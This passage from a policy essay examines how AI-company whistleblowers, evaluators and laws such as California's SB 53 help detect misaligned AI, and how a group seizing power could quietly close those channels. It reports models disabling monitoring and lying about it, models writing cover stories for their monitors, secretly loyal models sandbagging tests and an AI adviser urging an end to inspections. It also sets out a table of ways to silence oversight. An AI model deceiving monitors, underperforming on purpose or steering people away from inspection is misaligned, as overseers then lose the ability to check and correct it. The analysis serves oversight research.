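| Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 | Some researchers feared human extinction | No |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, October 2026 | A dispute over monitoring and outside access | No |
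| Two OpenAI employees, reported in 2026 | Executives had heard a warning about poor monitoring | No |
| Sources in the Axios report, November 2026 | Unreleased models hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it | Yes, but with few details |

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles the later dismissals. By his own account, he sent the board a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against spies after a serious security incident, and OpenAI gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, citing a brainstorming document that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing confidential details. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI hadn't publicly responded to this claim when Mowshowitz summarised it in June 2024. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for taking a security problem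 to its own board.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information after other routes had failed. All four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names, so some employees feared speaking out long before October 2026. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

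In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. Their explanation was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving any. The signatory Daniel Kokotajlo said he had expected to lose his vested shares in the company for refusing to sign a promise never to criticise it. But another signatory, Neel Nanda, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about and had signed on principle. So we can't tell from the lack of details how much the signatories were holding back.

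In the July 2024 complaint, whistleblowers also claimed that OpenAI had made employees sign illegally restrictive agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The article mentions a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4o despite employees' concerns about the schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Both allegations concern the company's process or candour rather than a model's behaviour.

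Coxon's resignation had a large effect, although he disclosed no new facts about any model. He said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days later with a public warning that spread widely. An outside investigation of one company had therefore helped persuade an employee of another to speak. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slowing the most advanced research. Other former employees have mostly argued about policy. In October, for example, a former OpenAI safety lead called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

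The most useful warning on the list stayed inside OpenAI until it was too late. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The House Democrats described this exchange in their October letter, citing The New York Times, and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its reply to an earlier letter. The warning concerned a gap in monitoring rather than something a model had done, but it was specific, early and apparently right. If the employees had told an evaluator with the power to publish, OpenAI would have found it harder to put the schedule first.

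### The November report on unreleased models

The Axios report of 24 November comes closest to an employee disclosure of new misaligned behaviour. Mills wrote that the most advanced internal models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Insiders were debating whether to keep new models for internal use instead of releasing them, and some thought that companies should stop training them. Anthropic said in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

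The important new claim was that some models wrote cover stories for their monitors. This is much stronger evidence of misalignment than the accompanying claim that models were showing less of their reasoning, which may just reflect how companies now build and train them. But the report doesn't include the names of the models, the tests involved or how often the models wrote cover stories. Outside researchers couldn't try to reproduce the behavior because the models were unreleased.

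Even so, the report gave legislators and evaluators something specific to ask about. It may also have given the companies a reason to look for the sources. IBTimes UK notes that in premarket trading that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time, though the report may not have been the cause.

Most detailed evidence of misaligned behaviour has come from sources other than employees, including the companies themselves. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Employees may rarely reveal such behaviour because the companies usually publish it anyway, in which case losing employee disclosures would make it only slightly harder to detect. Or employees may know of much worse behaviour and be too afraid or too loyal to describe it. The public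 record would look the same in either case, so the rarity of these disclosures is weak evidence that employees have nothing to disclose.

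## Studies of past whistleblowers and the laws for AI workers

Too few AI employees have spoken out for researchers to estimate how much early warning depends on them. Fraud researchers have many more cases, and they estimate that employees expose between a sixth and a quarter of the frauds that come to light. The laws written for AI workers leave out much of what this research suggests persuades people to speak out.

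### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits because lawyers sue almost automatically when bad news hits a share price, so a serious fraud was unlikely to surface without one. They removed smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and a few other groups, which left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom.

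For each case, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the fraud to light. That person wasn't always the one the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already emerging when the employee Sherron Watkins's information came out.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 216 cases |
|---|---|
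| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 7% |

Employees exposed as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined, although most employees, unlike auditors and the SEC, have no duty to look for fraud. The true figure for employees may be higher, since some journalists' sources are employees who never come forward. Journalists matter most in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

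*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a newer and larger study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases. ACFE members described frauds they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External auditors found no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds.

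The two studies looked at different kinds of wrongdoing. In ACFE's cases the organisation was the victim, and many tipsters told their boss, so its figures mostly show how well reporting works when the people in charge want to know. Dyck and colleagues studied companies accused of misleading shareholders, which is closer to a company hiding a dangerous model. Detection also seems to be harder when leaders are the culprits. In ACFE's data, frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

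Neither study directly measures how much the detection of fraud depends on employees. If an employee exposes a fraud this year, an auditor might have found it next year anyway, so losing employee tips would leave fewer than 24 in 100 frauds permanently hidden. But the delay would do harm, and an AI system might be much harder to correct a year later. The studies also necessarily exclude frauds that nobody exposed.

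### Frauds have human authors

The figures transfer imperfectly to AI because at least one person knows about every fraud. A clerk who invents a supplier knows that the supplier doesn't exist, and an accomplice may know too. ACFE also found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays. An AI system could pursue a goal that no human knows about, which would leave no accomplice to confess. Engineers may still find the problem by reading logs, but they have to detect it before they can report it. The fraud figures therefore probably overstate how much the detection of misalignment depends on people who speak out.

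The comparison works better for what a company does after someone has noticed a problem. Several people would know, and some might object, if executives carried on after hearing that monitoring was inadequate, if a company kept quiet after learning that a model had deceived it, or if leaders had staff secretly train a model to serve them personally. Employees are therefore likely to matter more for disclosing problems than for detecting them.

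### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people blow the whistle and what harm they suffer for it. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker give many results as ranges because they couldn't find the facts for every whistleblower.

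At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although few whistleblowers had any prospect of a reward. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. This suggests that internal channels often failed to satisfy the people who tried them.

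Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% unjustly lost their jobs. At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half, but helped the careers of at least 17%.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous people whose reports succeeded. It therefore can't show how whistleblowers differ from colleagues who stayed silent. The sample also makes anonymity look rarer than it is. Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought it, whereas Dyck and colleagues found that employees who exposed frauds hid their identities in 45% of cases. In 82% of the cases where employees gave their names, they alleged that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

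From these cases and earlier research, Beri and Baker derive ten recommendations for a central government office that would handle reports from the whole AI industry. It would:

- pay whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties that result from their reports
- have legal protections against retaliation behind it, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence
- accept anonymous reports and guard them against hackers
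- have enough staff to read what it receives
- publicise its work and advise people who aren't sure whether they have anything to report

Staffing is a problem for the existing whistleblower offices. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say the team that sorts the tips has only 30 to 50 people.

The evidence that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing is better than the evidence that job protection does. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. The whistleblowers who won such cases received an average of $46.7 million. Health care may differ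 from other industries in other ways, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for some of them. They found no evidence that the job protections Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect, so a law that only bans retaliation may change very little.

### California's SB 53

California has the most relevant law for AI workers because many of the leading developers are based there. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

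Any employee may report a breach of SB 53 to the government. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that courts may have to decide whether the term covers a few members of the safety team or a large share of the staff.

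The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. This threshold is poorly suited to early warnings, which tend to look minor at first. The OpenAI team that saw agents leaving notes for one another in May 2026 would have struggled to explain how this behavior could lead to more than 50 deaths. The Institute for Law & AI fears that employees who can't calculate the harm will stay silent.

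Another part of the law suits misalignment much better. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident counts even if nobody was hurt. The unreleased models that reportedly wrote cover stories for their monitors in November might qualify. The law would protect an employee who told the Attorney General because they reasonably believed the company had failed to report such an incident.

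Employees can also report materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that a company's published description of its monitoring is false might find that easier to prove than a danger to 50 people.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix it. The list doesn't include journalists or independent evaluators, so the law would have given the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October little protection for their conversations with METR and Ryan Greenblatt.

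An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win. They can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. These remedies are useful, but the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

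Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update an employee who files a report every month and send its officers and directors a summary every quarter. The company must also tell staff about their rights in writing every year.

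SB 53 therefore meets Beri and Baker's recommendations on retaliation and awareness, and partly meets the one on anonymity. It creates no specialist office and offers no rewards. Copying the SEC's reward system wouldn't help much unless the legislature also raised the penalties, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, while Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

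### European rules and the federal bill

The EU's AI Act relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019, which EU countries must write into their own laws. In the United States, senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It had not become law by June 2026, when House members included whistleblower protections in a wider draft bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Federal bill as introduced |
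|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, with wider protection for those who manage serious risks | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53 and, for covered employees, catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law on AI, serious dangers that a company fails to address, and security lapses |
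| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and responsible colleagues | The employer, public authorities and, in some circumstances, the public | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies through national courts | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

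The European rules protect more people. Unlike SB 53, they cover whistleblowers' relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI considers important because both partners in San Francisco Bay Area couples often work in AI. The EU AI Office also accepts anonymous reports online.

The European directive's most valuable protection is for people who go public, such as by talking to the press. It applies if the authorities fail to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if the person reasonably believes that the authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer. An employee facing a captured regulator would need this protection, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

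But European law would do little for most people at the leading American developers. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but if they were fired for it, they probably couldn't ask a European court to reinstate them. The report would also have to concern a breach of the AI Act, which barely covers models used only inside a company.

The federal bill would cover contractors and let employees report a serious danger without having to estimate the number of deaths. But it would not give whistleblowers a share of any penalty, so it too relies mainly on protection against retaliation.

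### The draft that would displace state laws

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It has no legal force, and its sponsors can change it before they introduce a bill.

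The draft would replace many of the state rules with similar federal ones. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's provisions, including those on incident reports and whistleblower protections, closely follow the approach of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the draft could override all three states' laws for frontier developers but would leave state laws of "general applicability" in place. Overriding SB 53 would also end California's requirement that large developers publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

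California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, but it would be less useful to AI workers. It protects employees who report a breach of the law, so it can't protect someone who reports a breach of a state rule that no longer applies. A coalition of whistleblower groups made this argument in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), six months before the draft appeared. The coalition supported the federal whistleblower bill but opposed any deal that offered it in exchange for the states' power to regulate AI.

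Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. The draft's supporters could fairly reply that a national rule would protect workers in the many states that have no such law. For early warning, the main drawback is that the federal government would become responsible for enforcement that states can now carry out without its permission.

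### Protections that a ruling group could control

A ruling group that controlled only a company would still have to deal with state officials and judges. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, so he is willing to confront a leading developer, at least after it has caused harm. He may be able to do less with an early warning. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law. It also notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

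The internal channel would be much easier for such a group to control. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must withhold a report from any officer or director whom the employee accuses. This works if only one director is corrupt, but if the whole leadership is involved, an employee who accuses one director may alert all the others. Anonymity doesn't help much either when only three people could have known what the report contains.

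A ruling group in the White House would control many of the federal officials who are supposed to receive employees' reports. Under the federal bill, a fired employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, whose head the president can fire. The employee could later go to a federal court, whose judges are harder to remove. SB 53 has an advantage here because a state Attorney General and state courts don't answer to the president. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A president who had taken power illegally would insist that his AI projects were lawful, and somebody would have to persuade a court that they weren't.

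Even an honest court might act too late, because a retaliation case can take years and a ruling group might need only months to secure its position. Reinstatement would also be a poor remedy if the group controlled the company.

The warning could also stop with the official who receives it. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. That caution is reasonable, but it means SB 53 doesn't guarantee that the public will learn of the warning. If the officials were loyal to the ruling group, the employee's remaining option would be to go to a journalist, which SB 53 does not protect.

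### Contractors and classified work

SB 53 doesn't cover contractors. An earlier version of the bill did, but legislators removed that coverage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of faults and to run safety evaluations. Contractors who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees, but few people would risk their livelihood on that argument. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers to public health and safety, so in some respects it protects AI workers better than California's specialised law.

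SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators either, so an evaluator who loses access after an unwelcome finding can't claim retaliation under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by the governor, had recommended legal safe harbours for evaluators alongside whistleblower protections. A ruling group inside a company could exploit this gap by replacing its safety staff with contractors, who would do the same testing but have much weaker legal protection if they reported what they found.

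Classification would remove most of the remaining protections. If the US government classified an AI project, an engineer could not lawfully take its secrets to a journalist, or to a state Attorney General who wasn't authorized to see them. They would have to use approved channels inside the government, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. The EU directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

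Beri and Baker's cases show how risky it is to go outside those channels. Intelligence was the most common industry in their sample, at 20% of cases. Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both went to prison for leaking classified US documents.

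## How a group seizing power would treat these channels

Outsiders who could discover a group's plan to seize power using AI could also discover signs that its AI was misaligned. An auditor who can find a goal that an AI picked up by accident can also find one that somebody trained into it on purpose, and an engineer reading an odd log may come across either. The group would therefore want to close the outside channels even if it had never considered misalignment. But it would also depend on its AI, which would give it a reason to keep some honest inspectors.

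### What would make a coup easier

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. The report considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that obey one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

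An AI workforce's obedience to one leader can be entirely public. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put his directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts allow it. Journalists and whistleblowers then have little to reveal. The officials could once have obstructed him by refusing to act, but AI now does their jobs.

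A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive could order an AI workforce to build one into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until AI systems loyal to him were running military equipment. The main obstacle to this plan is an auditor who could find the loyalty. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code used to train it and the history of changes to that code. An auditor looking for accidental misalignment would ask for much the same things. A planted loyalty may be easier to find than accidental misalignment, because somebody had to produce the data or code that created it. But Forethought warns that auditors could fail if they have too little access, or weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

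A small group could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Evaluators who test a company's internal models could reveal this, as could employees or anyone able to check how the company uses its computing power. But the group could tell a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests, and the evaluators would then unknowingly understate its abilities. A misaligned model might also underperform for its own reasons, so a test that detects deliberate underperformance would help against both dangers.

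The two searches overlap only partly. An AI that does exactly what a corrupt chief executive wants is obeying its operator, so an evaluator who looks only for disobedience could pass it. The group might even welcome that evaluator, because the evaluator's work would make its AI more reliable without threatening its plan.

### Closing the channels one at a time

In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, officers seize power abruptly. In an executive coup, a leader already in office gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader could close the outside channels just as gradually, with an ordinary explanation for each step.

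| Channel | A quiet way to close it | What the public would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Narrow the scope of their work, then let the agreement lapse | Thinner reports, then none |
| Government testers | Classify their results or appoint loyal managers | Perhaps nothing for months |
| Employees | Replace them with AI | Job cuts like those at other companies |
| Victims | Blame the attack on somebody else | An attack with no known culprit |
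| The press | Remove its sources | Fewer stories |

A company can narrow an evaluator's work without breaking any law. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that METR's autumn study of Anthropic was meant to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that check was dropped midway. There may have been a good reason, but a group seizing power would also give a plausible explanation for dropping a check.

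A government can silence testers without firing them by classifying their results. Classification has a legitimate use, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. A government could start by classifying findings about hacking and later do the same with findings about misalignment. Many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved both, so officials would hardly need to reinterpret the rules.

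A leader can also present taking over an agency as a precaution. A commenter on Forethought's announcement of its report suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI companies. The agency would keep its name and go on testing models, but its findings would go to people who owed their jobs to the leader. A government that already decides which testers see a model, as the White House did in September 2026, may not need to replace anybody.

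Dismissing staff attracts more attention than other ways of silencing them. OpenAI's three dismissals in October led to an open letter and questions from Congress within the month. A patient group would keep potential critics in well-paid jobs, away from the sensitive models, until it no longer needed them.

Journalists matter most during the coup itself. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. Plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have won, and every officer who stays silent makes the claim more believable. Davidson thinks a tenth of the armed forces could be enough if the rest did nothing. In an AI-enabled coup, a credible report that the plotters couldn't control their own AI would give soldiers and officials a reason to hesitate. The group would want to suppress such a report whether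 or not it was true, but especially if it was.

### Fewer people left to notice

A group seizing power would not have to silence staff whom AI had already replaced. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean AI companies passing their research to AI agents. The agents take over the work, its review, and eventually the decisions about what to do next. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by November 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

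Companies have also handed off much of the review to automated monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, human reviewers see at most about one in a million. Anthropic's staff know more than they would from these reviews alone, because engineers also see some of what agents do in their ordinary work. Even so, whoever controls the monitors decides where their alerts go, unless they are designed to alert outsiders.

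Automation can protect a plot by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. Suppose a plot needs help from 50 people, each with a 5% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them talks is about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance falls to about 14%. Automation could hide misalignment even better. If agents do both the work and the review, there may be nobody at the company who knows that its AI is pursuing a goal of its own.

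Companies have commercial reasons to automate, unrelated to seizing power. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so removing people makes the process much faster. Pistillo and colleagues say that the leading companies expect to complete the handoff to AI in 2027 or 2028. A ruling group might therefore take over a company that already has few human witnesses, without having to dismiss any.

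That hasn't happened yet, because people still set the direction of research and approve the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Forethought recommends deliberately keeping some of this human involvement, with separate human teams controlling different stages of a model's development even after AI could do everything. This would preserve witnesses and prevent any single team from tampering with a model unnoticed. It would also slow development, which a company would find hard to accept while its rivals automated.

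### The leak in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years of AI development. It describes events in enough detail that we can remove one and ask what changes, but as fiction it can't show that any of them will happen.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 to do its AI research. The company's safety team finds worrying but inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been deceiving them about research that could expose it. In October 2027 somebody leaks an internal memo about these signs to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the US government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. The committee has to choose between continuing with Agent-4 and going back to a weaker model.

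The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The leak comes before the split, so it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. It mainly brings more people into the decision and puts them under public pressure.

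Suppose that nobody leaks the memo. The safety team has still found signs of misalignment, but OpenBrain's leaders and the few officials they confide in now decide whether to slow down. They are racing a Chinese rival and can tell themselves that the evidence proves nothing. Their own researchers may still persuade them to slow down, but no voters, legislators or allied governments are pressing them to do so. The ending in which AI kills everyone becomes more likely, because avoiding it would require a few people to act against their own interests without outside scrutiny.

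A ruling group could make the leak less likely by handing the safety team's work to AI well before anyone wrote the memo. The happier ending doesn't remove the worry about such groups either. It leaves a small circle of executives and officials in control of AI far more capable than any human, and the reader has to trust them to use it well.

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and signed the "Right to Warn" letter, so it isn't surprising that a leak has such a large effect in his story. The closest real event so far, the Axios report of November 2026 on unreleased models, had a smaller effect and at first drew mainly statements from legislators. But the report named no models. A leaked document about a particular model, like the memo the journalists have in the story, might have achieved more.

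### Why a ruler might want bad news

A person who seized power with AI would have more to fear from a disloyal AI than anyone else would. Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. A would-be ruler should therefore want to know whether an AI is misaligned before relying on it, and might pay for very good inspectors, who would look for the same problem that outside evaluators do.

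Egorov, Guriev and Sonin study a similar problem in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), which models a dictator who needs his officials to do their jobs well. A freer press reports on their failures, which lets him reward good officials and punish bad ones, but citizens read the same reports and may turn against him. A dictator who depends on competent government accepts that risk, while one with plenty of oil gets his income anyway, so he gains less from a free press and is more likely to suppress it. In data on many countries over time, Egorov and colleagues found that the press was less free in oil-rich economies, especially undemocratic ones.

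It's not obvious which of these dictators a ruler with AI would resemble. Forethought expects income from AI to work much like income from oil, because a government that could fund itself from AI companies would depend less on taxing its citizens and could neglect them. That suggests the ruler would shut the press down. But AI, unlike oil, can deceive its owner. A ruler who replaces his officials with AI still has subordinates whose work he can't fully see and who may be cleverer than he is, so he would have a greater need for an honest account of what they are doing.

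A free press would be a poor way to get that account. Journalists can see that a road is full of holes, but they can learn what a secret AI is doing only from someone with access to it. Auditors who reported only to the ruler would tell him more and threaten him less. Egorov and colleagues' model therefore gives good reason to expect rulers to look for misalignment, but not to expect them to leave the outside channels open.

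Private auditors would have serious weaknesses as a substitute for external ones. An auditor good enough to find a disloyal goal in an AI would also find any loyalty the ruler had planted there, and could then expose or blackmail him. He would have to choose auditors for discretion as well as skill, which would leave fewer candidates. Those he chose might be afraid to bring him bad news, as subordinates of powerful people often are. If he used AI auditors instead, they might be disloyal too. Forethought raises this problem for a case where one AI project is far ahead of all others and nobody outside it has the expertise to check it.

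The ruler's incentives also change over time. Suppose he believes that an outside evaluator would cut the chance of his AI betraying him from 10% to 5%, but would have a 20% chance of exposing his plot and ending it. He would shut the evaluator out. Once he was secure in power, exposure might have only a 1% chance of bringing him down, and he would do better to let the evaluator back in. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The plotting stage is also when he would be putting AI into the army and the government, and when a warning would be most useful. By the time he wanted the evaluator back, it might be too late to correct the AI.

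A misaligned AI might also persuade the ruler not to investigate it. A reply in the comments on Forethought's announcement describes a "divide and rule" strategy, in which AI gains influence for itself by offering ambitious people more power. An AI adviser following this strategy would have good reason to recommend ending inspections. The ruler would probably find the advice easy to accept, because the inspectors threatened him as well.

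### Whether a successful coup would show that the AI is loyal

The same discussion considered whether a coup by humans would make an AI takeover more or less likely. One commenter argued that if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and prevented it by ending the race between developers, then a human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". Someone replied that if a human takeover destroys 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover destroys all of it, a higher chance of human takeover is good news for anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10%.

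Lukas Finnveden, who wrote the report with Davidson and Rose Hadshar, agreed with part of this. He thought the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, because the coup would end the race inside that country. It would also be evidence that "alignment is working," since an AI capable of taking over a country had handed the power to the person who asked for it.

One objection to the claim about the race is that other countries would still be competing. Finnveden replied that if the country with coup-capable AI had a big lead, its AI would probably soon be able to end the international race too. He conceded that this doesn't work if the race is close. AISI found a gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models at hacking, which suggests a fairly close race, since China makes some of the best open-weight models. But that gap could become a very large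 lead if AI began to improve itself quickly.

How strongly a successful coup suggests that the AI is loyal depends on what a disloyal AI would do afterwards. The objector suggested that it might keep using the human ruler for as long as he was useful. Suppose that before the coup there is a 30% chance that the AI is disloyal, meaning that it secretly has aims of its own, and that a loyal AI always hands over power. If a disloyal AI would hand over power 10% of the time, a successful coup reduces the chance of disloyalty to about 4%. If it would do so 80% of the time, perhaps because a human figurehead makes it easier to deal with foreign governments, the chance falls only to about 26%. These figures are invented too, but they illustrate that a successful coup is strong evidence of loyalty only if a disloyal AI would probably take power for itself at once instead of waiting.

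Finnveden accepted the point, though he noted that people might reasonably call such an outcome an AI takeover with a human face. The Forethought report says that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI takes power for itself. The new ruler would find it hard to allow for this risk, because after the AI had helped him take power, he would be tempted to trust it completely and stop paying people to check it.

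The objector also saw evidence pointing the other way. Hardly anyone wants a coup, and measures such as audits and better security would make one much harder. A coup would therefore suggest that people had neglected those measures, and probably basic alignment work as well. This seems right, especially if the group had closed the outside channels beforehand. An outside observer should then expect more undiscovered faults in the AI, even if it had served the group well so far.

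Finnveden also gave a reason not to welcome coups. A plotter has to trust AI in order to seize power, and he can't easily use people to control it because most people oppose what he is doing. A misaligned AI could therefore very easily take over during the attempt. If the AI hands him power instead, it was probably well aligned, and there would probably have been no AI takeover without the coup either. On this view, successful coups mostly replace good outcomes, and AI takeovers happen in failed attempts.

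We should judge a coup attempt by all its possible outcomes, including AI ending up in charge. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. If there is a 20% chance of AI takeover without a coup attempt, the expected loss is 20%. Suppose also that every attempt ends with either a human or an AI in control. An attempt would then have to cut the chance of AI takeover to about 11% to keep the expected loss at 20%. If it raised the chance to 30%, the expected loss would be 37%.

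An attempt to seize power seems much more likely to raise the risk than to cut it nearly in half. A reply defending the Forethought report lists what plotters would probably do: train AI to conceal its loyalties and beat every audit, deploy it widely without proper safeguards, and follow an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Training a model to beat audits is particularly dangerous because the model could use the same skill to hide a goal of its own. This would make auditing harder even if the ruler wanted the auditors to succeed.

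The same reply argues that most defences against coups also protect against misaligned AI. Audits can find goals that were planted or that arose by accident, and good security stops both people and AI from tampering with a model. The main exception it gives is centralising AI development in a single project, which would probably make a human takeover more likely but might reduce the risk from misalignment.

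## Chernobyl, the US nuclear navy and a proposed state AI project

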